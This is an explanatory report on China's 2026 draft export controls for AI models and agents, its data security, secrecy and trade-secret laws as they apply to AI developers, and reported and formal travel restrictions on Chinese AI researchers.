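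Under the third trigger, a start-up in Hangzhou that agrees to an American takeover has to register even if its engineers and files stay there. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), noted that the duty goes beyond conventional technology transfers and could affect investments and company deals. In the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, Rong (2026) regards the attempted sale of the AI agent company Manus to Meta as one reason for the new rules.

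### When a model is restricted

A model that uses no protected data would still need a licence if it met any one of three tests, as Rong explains:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
3. Its performance ranks among the top ten in the world.

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen trains a model with 2.2 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text. Like many large models, it is divided into blocks called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. As a result, only 60 billion parameters are active at a time. To estimate the computing used in training, engineers multiply the active parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six. They use six because each active parameter needs about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the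 training software works out how to correct it. For this model:

6 × 60 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a ninth of the threshold. The developer would need to train the model on roughly 280 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. But the model would still need a licence because it has more than 2 trillion parameters.

If every parameter were active for every token, the same training would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, four times the computing threshold. Training a model divided into experts takes much less computing, which suits Chinese developers because they are short of advanced chips. Many of their models will therefore reach the size threshold long before the computing threshold.

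The size threshold is also easier to avoid. The Shenzhen developer could remove some of the experts to cut the model to 1.9 trillion parameters, while still using 60 billion per token. Training would cost about the same, and the model might be only slightly worse. It would then need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten.

Rong writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the global top ten.

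The draft has separate tests for agents. For instance, planning technology would be restricted if it could split a job into at least 20 linked subtasks with 80% accuracy and achieve a 90% success rate on those subtasks. An agent system would also be restricted if it could coordinate at least 60 agents at once or work with at least 200 outside tools, in either case with similar accuracy.

Twenty steps is not many for a leading agent, since AISI's simulated attack on a small company had 32. The percentages are harder to apply because they depend on the tasks. The same agent might complete 95% of its subtasks when booking travel but 60% when repairing software, and its developer could truthfully report either figure.

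### Using a model and receiving a copy

A MOFCOM spokesperson told reporters that the deciding factor under the draft is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The financial news site Wallstreetcn printed the spokesperson's answers in full in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

When a company in Jakarta uses a Chinese model through an app or a programming interface (API), its questions go to the developer's servers and only the answers come back. The model's weights stay on those servers, and the developer can close the company's account. If the developer instead installs the model on the company's own servers, the company's staff, or anyone who breaks in, can copy the weights, and the developer may be unable to disable that copy.

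For a restricted model, the draft and the spokesperson's answers lead to the following treatment:

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | No export licence needed |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence needed |
| Shares technology that is already public | No export licence needed |
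| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Automatic licences would also cover research with foreign partners, having chips made abroad and work on international standards. The spokesperson said companies could in effect export as soon as they had reported what they were doing.

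Developers often put servers near their foreign customers so that answers arrive faster. The weights then leave China, but the developer keeps control of them, so officials see less risk. The rules are most likely to affect customers that want a private copy of a model whose weights are not public. A bank in Singapore that can't send its clients' data to an outside server would have to wait while officials decided whether Baidu could install ERNIE 5.0 on the bank's own machines. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to important technology.

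Unrestricted API access also leaves distillation possible, because a developer can sell its model's answers to a foreign competitor without an export licence. The Chinese government may not mind much, since American models are still stronger and Chinese developers have more to gain from distillation than to lose.

### Open-weight releases

The proposed controls would exempt models that developers have already published, and future open releases would get automatic licences, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 would not, because Baidu has kept its weights private.

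The exemption covers only what a developer has made public. DeepSeek publishes weights and detailed papers but not its training data, so it couldn't use the exemption to sell a foreign partner a listed technique it hasn't published. Open release also wouldn't help with a model trained on core data. Liu Hongmei, one of the lawyers who joined the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can't export prohibited technology at all, which presumably rules out publishing it.

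DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first developers known to have used the registration system. According to Yuyuan Tantian, by 22 October, six days after the announcement, both had registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted the account's assurance that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The registration didn't open a new market, because people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

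The speed is encouraging for other developers, but a state-linked account published the report to calm the industry and didn't name the models. The two companies also only had to register, so their experience can't show how quickly officials will issue licences once the catalogue is final, or how they will treat a model that worries them.

Open releases don't fit the registration form very well either, because it asks for the recipient, the destination and the expected price.

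### Why Beijing wants the controls

MOFCOM describes the revision as routine. Its spokesperson said it wasn't aimed at any country and that the two ministries had revised the catalogue several times since 2001. The July 2025 revision supports this because it added technologies for making battery materials and extracting lithium and gallium, and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. Analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, said that China now exports technology as well as importing it, so it has more to protect.

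Regular revisions of the list are normal, but requiring companies to register exports while the public is still commenting on it is less so, and the 2025 revision doesn't appear to have included such a requirement. Officials evidently thought some deals needed oversight before the list was final, or wanted to know about them before setting the rules.

Others see the controls as a response to US actions. Hsiao wrote in July that restrictions on China's best models would mirror recent US measures. A few weeks earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told The National that the October draft showed how fragile the US-China trade truce was, and that the US might retaliate with its own restrictions.

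The timing doesn't fit simple retaliation very well. Officials began drafting in the first half of 2026, and the American order came only on 12 June. The draft also lets American users keep using Chinese models online, although a government that wanted to retaliate could have cut them off.

American rules seem to have influenced the design of China's draft. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced licensing for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models whose weights were public. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. China's draft uses the same computing threshold and a similar exemption, and the MOFCOM spokesperson acknowledged that officials had drawn on international practice.

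The draft applies the same tests to every destination, which mostly fits Yuyuan Tantian's argument that China, unlike the US, controls technologies rather than favouring some countries over others. But the registration form includes the technology's destination, and MOFCOM has promised easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. Licensing officials will presumably also treat an application to install a model in Washington differently from one to install it in Jakarta.

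In July Trivium China described Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of its open models. The October draft is much milder. Officials chose to require an automatic licence for each large open release, when an ordinary licence would have stopped or delayed many of them. Open models help Chinese developers win users abroad, and the government has often praised these models.

But a developer that once simply published its weights would now have to tell the state first. If a future model could design a dangerous virus, or if Beijing decided that its developers had overtaken the Americans and no longer needed to give models away, officials could delay the licence or replace it with an ordinary one. Even if officials don't use that power now, developers may start consulting them informally before planning a release.

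The draft suggests that Beijing is more worried about companies and know-how leaving China than about foreigners using Chinese models. It requires registration for takeovers but not for API access, and an ordinary licence mainly when someone else would gain control of the technology.

### Vague tests and weak enforcement

The top-ten test is the vaguest. Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian names a ranking that officials would use, and the many public rankings differ. A model could be seventh for coding and fifteenth for mathematics. Its rank also depends on what other companies release. A developer might apply for a licence when its model is ninth, but no longer need one two months later because three American releases have pushed the model out of the top ten.

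Unlike a fixed number, a ranking doesn't go out of date as training methods improve. MOFCOM has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but revising it usually takes months.

The computing test also leaves open which computing counts. Developers now use large amounts of computing for reinforcement learning after the main training run, and more for experiments they discard. Some models would need a licence only if officials counted this computing as well as the main run. It is unclear how the test would apply to a company that further trains someone else's open model. The extra training might use very few operations, but the finished model also depends on all the earlier ones.

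Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but usually only the developer knows how much computing went into training it. A developer that understates the figure, by mistake or deliberately, is unlikely to be caught unless officials inspect its records or an employee reports it. Even Yuyuan Tantian, which defends the draft, says companies now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

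Export licensing is harder to apply to models trained abroad. If a Chinese developer rents a data centre in Malaysia and trains a model there, the finished weights were never in China, so they haven't moved out of it. The methods did leave China, as did some of the engineers and perhaps the data. Officials could treat that transfer as the export, but they would have to identify which of the methods were on the list. The proposed automatic licence for data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad would cover some of this training, but a rented data centre doesn't obviously qualify.

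Model weights, unlike machinery, can leave China over the internet without customs officers seeing them. Licensing therefore works best with large developers such as Alibaba, which are headquartered in China, have many other businesses to protect and would struggle to export a leading model unnoticed. A start-up that moved its founders and engineers to Singapore before its technology met any of the tests would have no listed technology to register.

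## China's data and secrecy laws

Even a Chinese AI developer that exports no technology can't freely send its data abroad. The Data Security Law and the rules under it control where data may go, and secrecy laws punish people who pass on sensitive material. These laws apply to every industry, but chatbot companies hold users' private conversations, an unusual kind of data that competitors can't scrape and that shows what people ask for and which answers satisfy them.

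### Important data and core data

China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021 and covers any record of information. It grades data by their value to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak or misuse could do. In DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), core data are those that bear on national security, the foundations of the economy, people's basic welfare or other major public concerns. The law doesn't define "important data", and each region and ministry draws up its own list under a national coordinating body.

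A company that holds important data must put named people in charge of security, assess the risks and report them to regulators. Since 20 August 2026, the assessment and report have been due every year, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*. The assessment covers risks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and models that memorise personal information and later reveal it. If the company merges with another, it must report the data's recipient to the authorities.

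The law requires stricter management of core data but leaves the details to other rules. A company that breaks those rules and endangers national security faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan (up to about $1.4 million), and officials can close the business.

Companies have worried about being punished for failing to recognise important data. Zhou, Gao and Zhao (2026) report in *An Overview of the Developments in China's Data Security and Important Data* that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the data regulator, gave an assurance in May 2025 that it won't penalise a company for this if no standard exists for the company's industry and no official has told the company to act. This may not help AI developers much, because a standard for identifying important industrial data already covers software and IT services, and its criteria include data relevant to AI security. A developer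 may therefore have to examine its own data and file a list of important data without waiting for an official to tell it to.

A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must also follow some of the rules for important data, and a popular chatbot can easily have that many users.

### Approval to send data abroad

The CAC relaxed its rules on transferring data abroad in March 2024. In a security assessment, the strictest of the three procedures, the CAC decides whether a transfer would endanger national security or the public interest. For less sensitive transfers, a company can sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient or obtain a certificate for its handling of personal data. Rules for the certificates took effect on 1 January 2026 (Mao et al.). The thresholds below come from Hao's (2024) translation of the rules, *Provisions on Promoting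 and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*.

| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | Security assessment |
| Personal information of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
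| Personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these |
| Data containing no personal information or important data | None of these |

Sensitive information includes medical and bank records. The totals run from 1 January each year, so a company can't avoid an assessment by sending data in many small batches. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, generally need an assessment however few people's data they send. An approval lasts three years, and the company can apply to extend it for three more.

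Some transfers of personal information are exempt whatever their size, including those needed to book a hotel, manage staff or respond to an emergency. Another exemption lets developers bring foreign users' conversations to China, process them there and send them back, provided they don't mix in personal information or important data from China.

A company also needs the Chinese government's approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. A developer sued in California over its training data would need this approval before handing over records stored in China.

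### State secrets and unclassified material

China's revised State Secrets Law, which took effect on 1 May 2024, kept the old, broad definition of a state secret (Ross, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024). A state secret is a matter that is vital to national security and interests and has been classified through a legal process, and it can come from science and technology, among other fields (LexisNexis, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). A training method therefore doesn't become a state secret just because it is valuable. If a private developer holds state secrets, the most likely reason is that it works for the government or the army.

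The revision also covers harmless data that become secret when combined. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that organisations with access to state secrets must protect such data. This poses a problem for AI developers because their work involves combining data. For example, a developer that collected thousands of public procurement notices could end up identifying the army's suppliers.

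Another grey area is "work secrets", unclassified information that government bodies produce or receive in their work and that could do harm if it leaked. Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the duty to protect this information falls on officials rather than companies, and that the term has been in China's civil service law since 2005. Morrison Foerster advises companies that deal with state bodies to be careful, since they may receive such information. The two views are compatible, because a developer that builds a chatbot for a city government will probably find in its contract the same duty that the law puts on the agency.

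The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, goes further. According to China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), espionage includes stealing, or illegally buying or providing, any document or data "related to national security or interests". The material doesn't have to be classified, and the buyer can be a foreign company, whereas Britain's trade-secrets offence requires a link to a foreign state. A Chinese engineer who illegally sold a foreign start-up the test results of a model used by the army could therefore face an espionage investigation even if the results weren't classified. Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) pointed out that the law left key terms undefined. According to China Daily's text, the law allows up to 15 days' detention and a fine of 50,000 yuan, or more if the person made a larger profit, even when the conduct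 isn't serious enough to be a crime.

The law also requires much of what British agencies only recommend. Every company must take precautions against espionage and educate its staff. Companies that the state considers especially vulnerable must also isolate sensitive premises, install technical protections and check that former employees keep their obligations for a set period after leaving. The law also gives state security officers intrusive powers over developers. They can inspect a developer's computers with the approval of a city-level chief, order it to fix weaknesses, and seize the equipment if it refuses. Employees must answer officers' questions in espionage investigations.

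### The 2026 rules on trade secrets and supply chains

Most AI methods are neither state secrets nor related to national security, so developers rely on trade-secret law to protect them. New rules from China's market regulator, in force since 1 June 2026, expressly protect data, algorithms and computer code as trade secrets, according to Greenberg Traurig. The rules apply only if the owner has kept the information confidential. A developer that suspects a competitor of stealing its training method can complain to the regulator, whose inspectors can enter the competitor's premises, question staff and seize evidence. This helps small companies that couldn't collect the evidence themselves.

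The rules are also written to cover theft abroad that harms competition in China, although Chinese inspectors can't search offices in the United States. Reverse engineering a publicly sold product remains lawful, so the legal status of distillation is unclear, as it is in Britain.

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on industrial and supply chain security. Under Article 12, as translated in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, companies "shall" improve their risk controls so that their own core technologies, systems and data are "safe and controllable". Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes this as encouragement, not an obligation. Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026) also translates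 the word as "shall", so Morgan Lewis is probably wrong about the wording. The firm may still be right about the effect, because the article sets no penalty of its own.

Other articles are aimed at outsiders and let officials act against anyone who breaks Chinese rules while collecting information about supply chains in China. The law firm Morgan Lewis thinks this could cover questionnaires and site visits by foreign buyers. An American investor might be taking a risk by asking a Chinese developer where it got its Nvidia chips, which would help a developer that wanted to keep this from the US government.

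The regulations also allow penalties for foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese ones and harm China's supply chains. A foreign cloud provider that closed a Chinese developer's account to comply with American rules could lose the right to invest in China. Anyone in China who fails to carry out such penalties may face limits on sending data abroad. Linklaters reports that China has already enforced its April rules, which include a companion decree on foreign jurisdiction, in response to a European Commission investigation into subsidies.

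### Sending user logs to Singapore

A developer in Shanghai wants its subsidiary in Singapore to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on more specific material. The material is this year's conversations with 1.5 million users in China, 30,000 of whom discussed their health. The developer would need several permissions:

1. **From the users.** Each user must give separate consent to the transfer. The exemption for carrying out a contract probably doesn't apply, because the chatbot would work without the Singapore project.
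2. **From the CAC.** The developer must apply for a security assessment through the regulator's Shanghai office. The 1.5 million users would be enough to require one, and so would the 30,000 with health information. Any important data in the logs would need approval too.
3. **From secrecy officials, if the logs contain state secrets.** This could happen if government departments use the chatbot. The sensible course would be to remove those conversations.
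4. **From the Ministry of Commerce, if the model is on its list.** Sending unpublished weights to Singapore is a technology export. Under the October 2026 draft the developer only has to register it for now, but could need a licence once the list is final.

It must also assess the effect on users' privacy, sign a contract with the subsidiary on how it will use and protect the logs, and keep records for at least three years.

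Keeping the logs on a server in Shanghai and letting the Singapore engineers log in probably wouldn't help. China's 2026 guidelines on car data count access from abroad as a transfer, Greenberg Traurig explains, and a chatbot company should expect the same treatment. If the developer made no other transfers that year and sent the logs of only 9,000 users, it could use a standard contract or a certificate instead of an assessment. With 90,000 users it would need none of these, but only if no conversation contained sensitive information. That would be hard to show, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts.

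The simplest solution is to fine-tune the model in Shanghai and send only the finished weights to Singapore. The logs then stay in China, unless the model has memorised parts of them, but the technology export rules still apply to the weights. If the logs included important data, the Commerce Ministry's draft would also make the model itself a restricted export.

### Relaxed rules and cautious companies

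Officials say companies exaggerate the restrictions. The CAC has stressed that its transfer controls cover only personal information and important data, according to Geopolitechs, although export controls and secrecy law still apply to the rest. It has also made concessions, such as doubling the time for filing the new risk reports from 10 working days in the draft to 20. Ten provincial-level free trade zones have published lists of data that still need approval, and qualifying companies can send other data abroad without it, as Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* explains. In April 2026 Shanghai extended its list to the whole city.

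These concessions do little for AI developers. China Briefing reports that Shanghai's list covers reinsurance, shipping, commercial trade and meteorology. Companies normally have to work in a listed sector to benefit, so the developer in the example probably couldn't.

The concessions have not ended complaints about vagueness. Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* cites media reports that European officials have said the definition of important data makes it hard for companies to send some non-personal data to their headquarters. Morrison Foerster advises multinational companies to store and process Chinese data in China where possible, which is more than the law generally requires. This caution is understandable because managers can be fined personally, by up to 1 million yuan in serious cases.

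The published cases that lawyers and researchers cite involve other kinds of company. In 2025, police penalised the Shanghai branch of the fashion company Dior for sending customers' information to France without an approved procedure, proper consent or encryption. Zhou and colleagues describe it as the first publicly reported penalty for an illegal transfer of personal information. That September, a company in Guiyang received only a warning after a cloud storage setting accidentally sent data abroad.

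An earlier case may better show how the system works. According to CNA, an American research organisation, in September 2022 the CAC asked Wind Information, China's biggest provider of financial data, to stop giving foreign customers information on who owns Chinese companies, and Wind complied. A developer that received a similar request about its user logs would probably comply too, and outsiders might never hear of it. The small number of published penalties is therefore poor evidence that officials leave AI developers alone.

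## China's travel restrictions on AI staff

Chinese officials also use informal instructions to control where AI staff travel. Some staff at private AI developers reportedly need permission to travel abroad, and the developer DeepSeek has reportedly held employees' passports. The government doesn't appear to have published any rules on this, and nearly everything known about it comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

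News reports often confuse these arrangements with exit bans, which are official orders that border officers enforce. Exit bans are based on published law, which since 15 September 2026 has expressly covered citizens who break the rules on technology exports.

Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain the difference between an employer's travel rules and a formal exit restriction using public officials, many of whom already need approval to travel. Leaving without approval, or keeping a passport that the employer should hold, is generally an internal matter. Border officers can enforce a restriction only after an authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration service. Another authority can still impose a ban even if the employer has approved the trip.

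The same distinction should apply to an engineer at a private company. An engineer whose employer holds their passport can't leave, with or without a formal ban, but if there is no ban, there is no official decision to appeal.

### From advice to approval

In one of the first reports, at the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal said that the Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States (cited in Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain them as bargaining chips. They were thinking of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the technology company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at America's request.

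GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned AI executives against visiting the US but did not officially ban it. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that the advice also covered America's allies. Executives who had to go were to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met. One founder of a large AI start-up reportedly cancelled an American trip in 2024 on official instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but the report doesn't establish that anyone told him to.

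Two weeks later, on 14 March, The Information published *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025). Three people familiar with DeepSeek told the publication that the company's executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Two other people said that Zhejiang's government had begun screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

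The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says that DeepSeek staff working on models had to surrender their passports. It adds that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the company or the state, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it covered. China's passport law forbids anyone from unlawfully withholding a passport, and none of these accounts gives a legal basis for DeepSeek to hold its employees' passports.

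Some later accounts get the date wrong. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, dates the start of the DeepSeek restrictions to "earlier this year", but also links them to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which was in January 2025. By May 2026, at least one company had been restricting travel for over a year.

By 26 May 2026, the restrictions appeared to have spread. According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials had begun to require approval for foreign travel by people in advanced AI work, including founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, but did not necessarily need permission. Officials were selecting people based on their importance to the country, not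 only their rank or employer.

Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that state-owned companies and universities have worked under travel restrictions for years. The focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new.

Bloomberg mentioned only state-owned enterprises holding staff passports, and said it was unclear how widely the approvals would apply. The Next Web's summary of that report went further, saying that companies across the industry were asking top engineers to hand over their passports and that the affected group was growing to "several thousand researchers". The Next Web gave no source for that number.

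In September the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported that China had extended its exit restrictions on AI specialists to their families, and that more people now needed approval. If this is right, an engineer can no longer count on moving a spouse and children abroad first.

### How much of this is reliable

All these accounts rest on unnamed sources. China's industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions. But three news organisations with their own sources have described restrictions that grew stricter over 15 months, and the state had long treated its own scientists and managers in the same way. The system therefore probably exists. Its size is much less certain, and no published figure shows whether it covers 50 people or 5,000.

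Bloomberg's sources refer only to the "relevant authorities", so it isn't clear which office decides whether AI staff may travel abroad. It also isn't known how long a decision takes, how often requests are refused, or whether staff can see the reasons for a refusal, appeal against it or get off the list after moving to less sensitive work. Taiwan also makes some researchers apply before visiting mainland China, but its law sets out who must apply and the fine for not doing so.

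### What Order No. 841 added

China's exit bans are older than the AI industry. The Chongqing government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026), an official list from June 2026, includes criminal suspects, people a court has barred from leaving because of an unsettled civil case, and employers who owe wages. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, is much broader. It lets State Council departments stop a citizen from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests. Months before the new rules existed, the authorities reportedly barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country.

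Premier Li Qiang signed those rules as State Council Order No. 841. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced them on 31 July. The order has 19 articles, many of them about travel warnings and visa agencies. Article 4 gives three grounds for an exit ban, which are set out below using the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

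| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Police detained the person for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| The person broke the law abroad and endangered national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
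| The person broke export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and other State Council departments | No limit stated |

The third ground matters most to AI developers. In an official explanation published by Zhitongcaijing (2026), the government said some people had left China and then illegally transferred technology overseas. The order lets the ministry that licenses technology exports act against individuals as well as companies.

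MOFCOM doesn't have to show that any harm has occurred, only that the violation "may endanger national industrial security or technological security", in Sinocism's translation. In *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, Hamamoto (2026), whose company sells export-control software, highlights the word "may" and compares the rule with Japanese rules that let officials stop a shipment because of a risk, except that the Chinese rule lets officials stop a person.

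The lack of a time limit is harder to justify. Zhou (2026), writing for the law firm DLA Piper in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, also notes that bans in technology cases have no fixed period. Because Article 4 does not require officials to review a ban, an engineer who leaked a training method could still be unable to leave long after the method had become common knowledge.

#### When an engineer could be banned

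Suppose an engineer leaves a developer in Hangzhou for a start-up in Singapore, teaches the new team, without an export licence, a method on China's list of restricted technologies, and then flies home. MOFCOM could decide that the engineer broke the technology-export rules and may have endangered technological security, and tell the immigration service to stop the engineer from leaving again. It might instead treat the teaching as illegal conduct abroad that endangered national security. A ban on that ground could last at most three years, so officials who wanted a longer ban would choose the technology ground.

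The engineer might also break a separate rule without changing employer. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示*, by another group of Han Kun lawyers (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), connects Article 4 with regulations on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. Those regulations forbid moving prohibited technology abroad by posting technical staff overseas, training people there or giving guidance across the border. A developer that sends engineers to set up a foreign laboratory should therefore check both what is on their laptops and what they will teach.

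An engineer who has only accepted a job in Singapore hasn't broken an export rule. Song and Guan conclude that officials may not ban someone under this ground just because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, the Japanese export-control centre, reads the order more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans whenever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of specific laws such as export controls.

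The text supports Song and Guan's reading that the technology ground requires a violation. But this protects engineers less than it seems to, because the 2013 law's broader ground doesn't require one. Officials can still use that ground to stop an engineer from leaving if they think the departure would itself endanger national security.

Article 3 of the order also requires travellers to give true and lawful reasons when they apply to leave, and officials can ask for documents and electronic data to check them. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but has arranged job interviews in California risks a refusal. A company that supplies a false invitation letter or supporting document faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $7,000).

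Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and a citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily becomes an American normally loses Chinese nationality. Article 4 therefore wouldn't cover a naturalised American who returns to work for Alibaba, but other laws let officials stop foreigners from leaving, for example when they are suspects in a criminal case.

#### Notice and appeal

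Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. This is an improvement on an unexplained refusal to return a passport. But officials need not give notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters".

This exception could cover many cases involving AI developers, because a ban imposed on the technology ground already depends on a security risk. Hamamoto suggests that a person might learn of the ban only at the airport. Even there, border officers tell the person only what is in the deciding authority's notice.

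#### Official assurances and known cases

In the week before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China tried to calm the public by saying the rules targeted those who break the law across borders and would not affect most people's lawful trips, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). This is believable as it applies to most people. The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) quotes a police university professor who counted more than 697 million border crossings in 2025, and the government is unlikely to want to examine the motive for each one.

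The assurance is less comforting for someone who knows how to train a leading model, because officials decide what counts as a danger to technological security. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders would learn how China uses the power only from actual cases.

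No such cases appear to be public yet. Hamamoto searched for them and for detailed rules on how officials should apply the order, but had found neither by 6 November 2026. The search covered a period of less than two months, and officials may withhold notice even from the person affected. A banned engineer who hoped to keep working in China would also have good reason to avoid publicity.

Song and Guan advise AI researchers to check before a trip whether the technical content they will discuss is controlled, and to keep a record of the check. In *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, CMS, another law firm, expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology exports, so their foreign partners may face longer negotiations and more paperwork. This works against MOFCOM's efforts to keep exports moving. For example, a developer may get its licence quickly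 while the engineer who should install the model in Jakarta is still waiting for permission to travel.

### Where Chinese AI researchers work

The case for restricting travel depends partly on how many good researchers would otherwise leave. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the former American think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field and uses the country of their first degree as their country of origin.

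| Share of these researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The first two rows imply that at least 62% of Chinese-educated researchers (18 of 29 percentage points) were working abroad in 2019. This minimum assumes that everyone working in China had studied there. By 2022 it had fallen to 40% (19 of 47 points). China was keeping or attracting back a larger share of its researchers well before the first reports of travel restrictions on AI staff.

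These figures have limits. Where someone took their first degree doesn't establish their nationality, and data from one conference miss engineers who build excellent models but seldom publish. The 2022 data also predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, when salaries and political suspicion rose.

In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. DeepSeek therefore didn't need a travel ban to assemble the team that built R1, but it may want one now that foreign competitors know the researchers' names.

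Researchers who leave China tend to stay abroad. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American universities or companies in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions. For Beijing, the best argument for the restrictions is that a departure is usually a long-term loss. But the study followed people already established in America, so it doesn't show how many of today's engineers in Hangzhou want to leave.

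The Next Web adds that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. It doesn't say how the figure was calculated or limit it to Chinese researchers. Most of that period came before the reported restrictions, so they can't explain much of the fall.

### Fewer leaks, earlier departures

Travel approval probably slows poaching. A foreign company can interview an engineer by video, but it usually wants the engineer to move, and officials can block or delay the move by refusing the trip. Restrictions also mean fewer conversations at conferences and dinners, where RAND's experts feared that people would say too much. They also protect executives from arrest abroad, such as the 2018 arrest of Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver.

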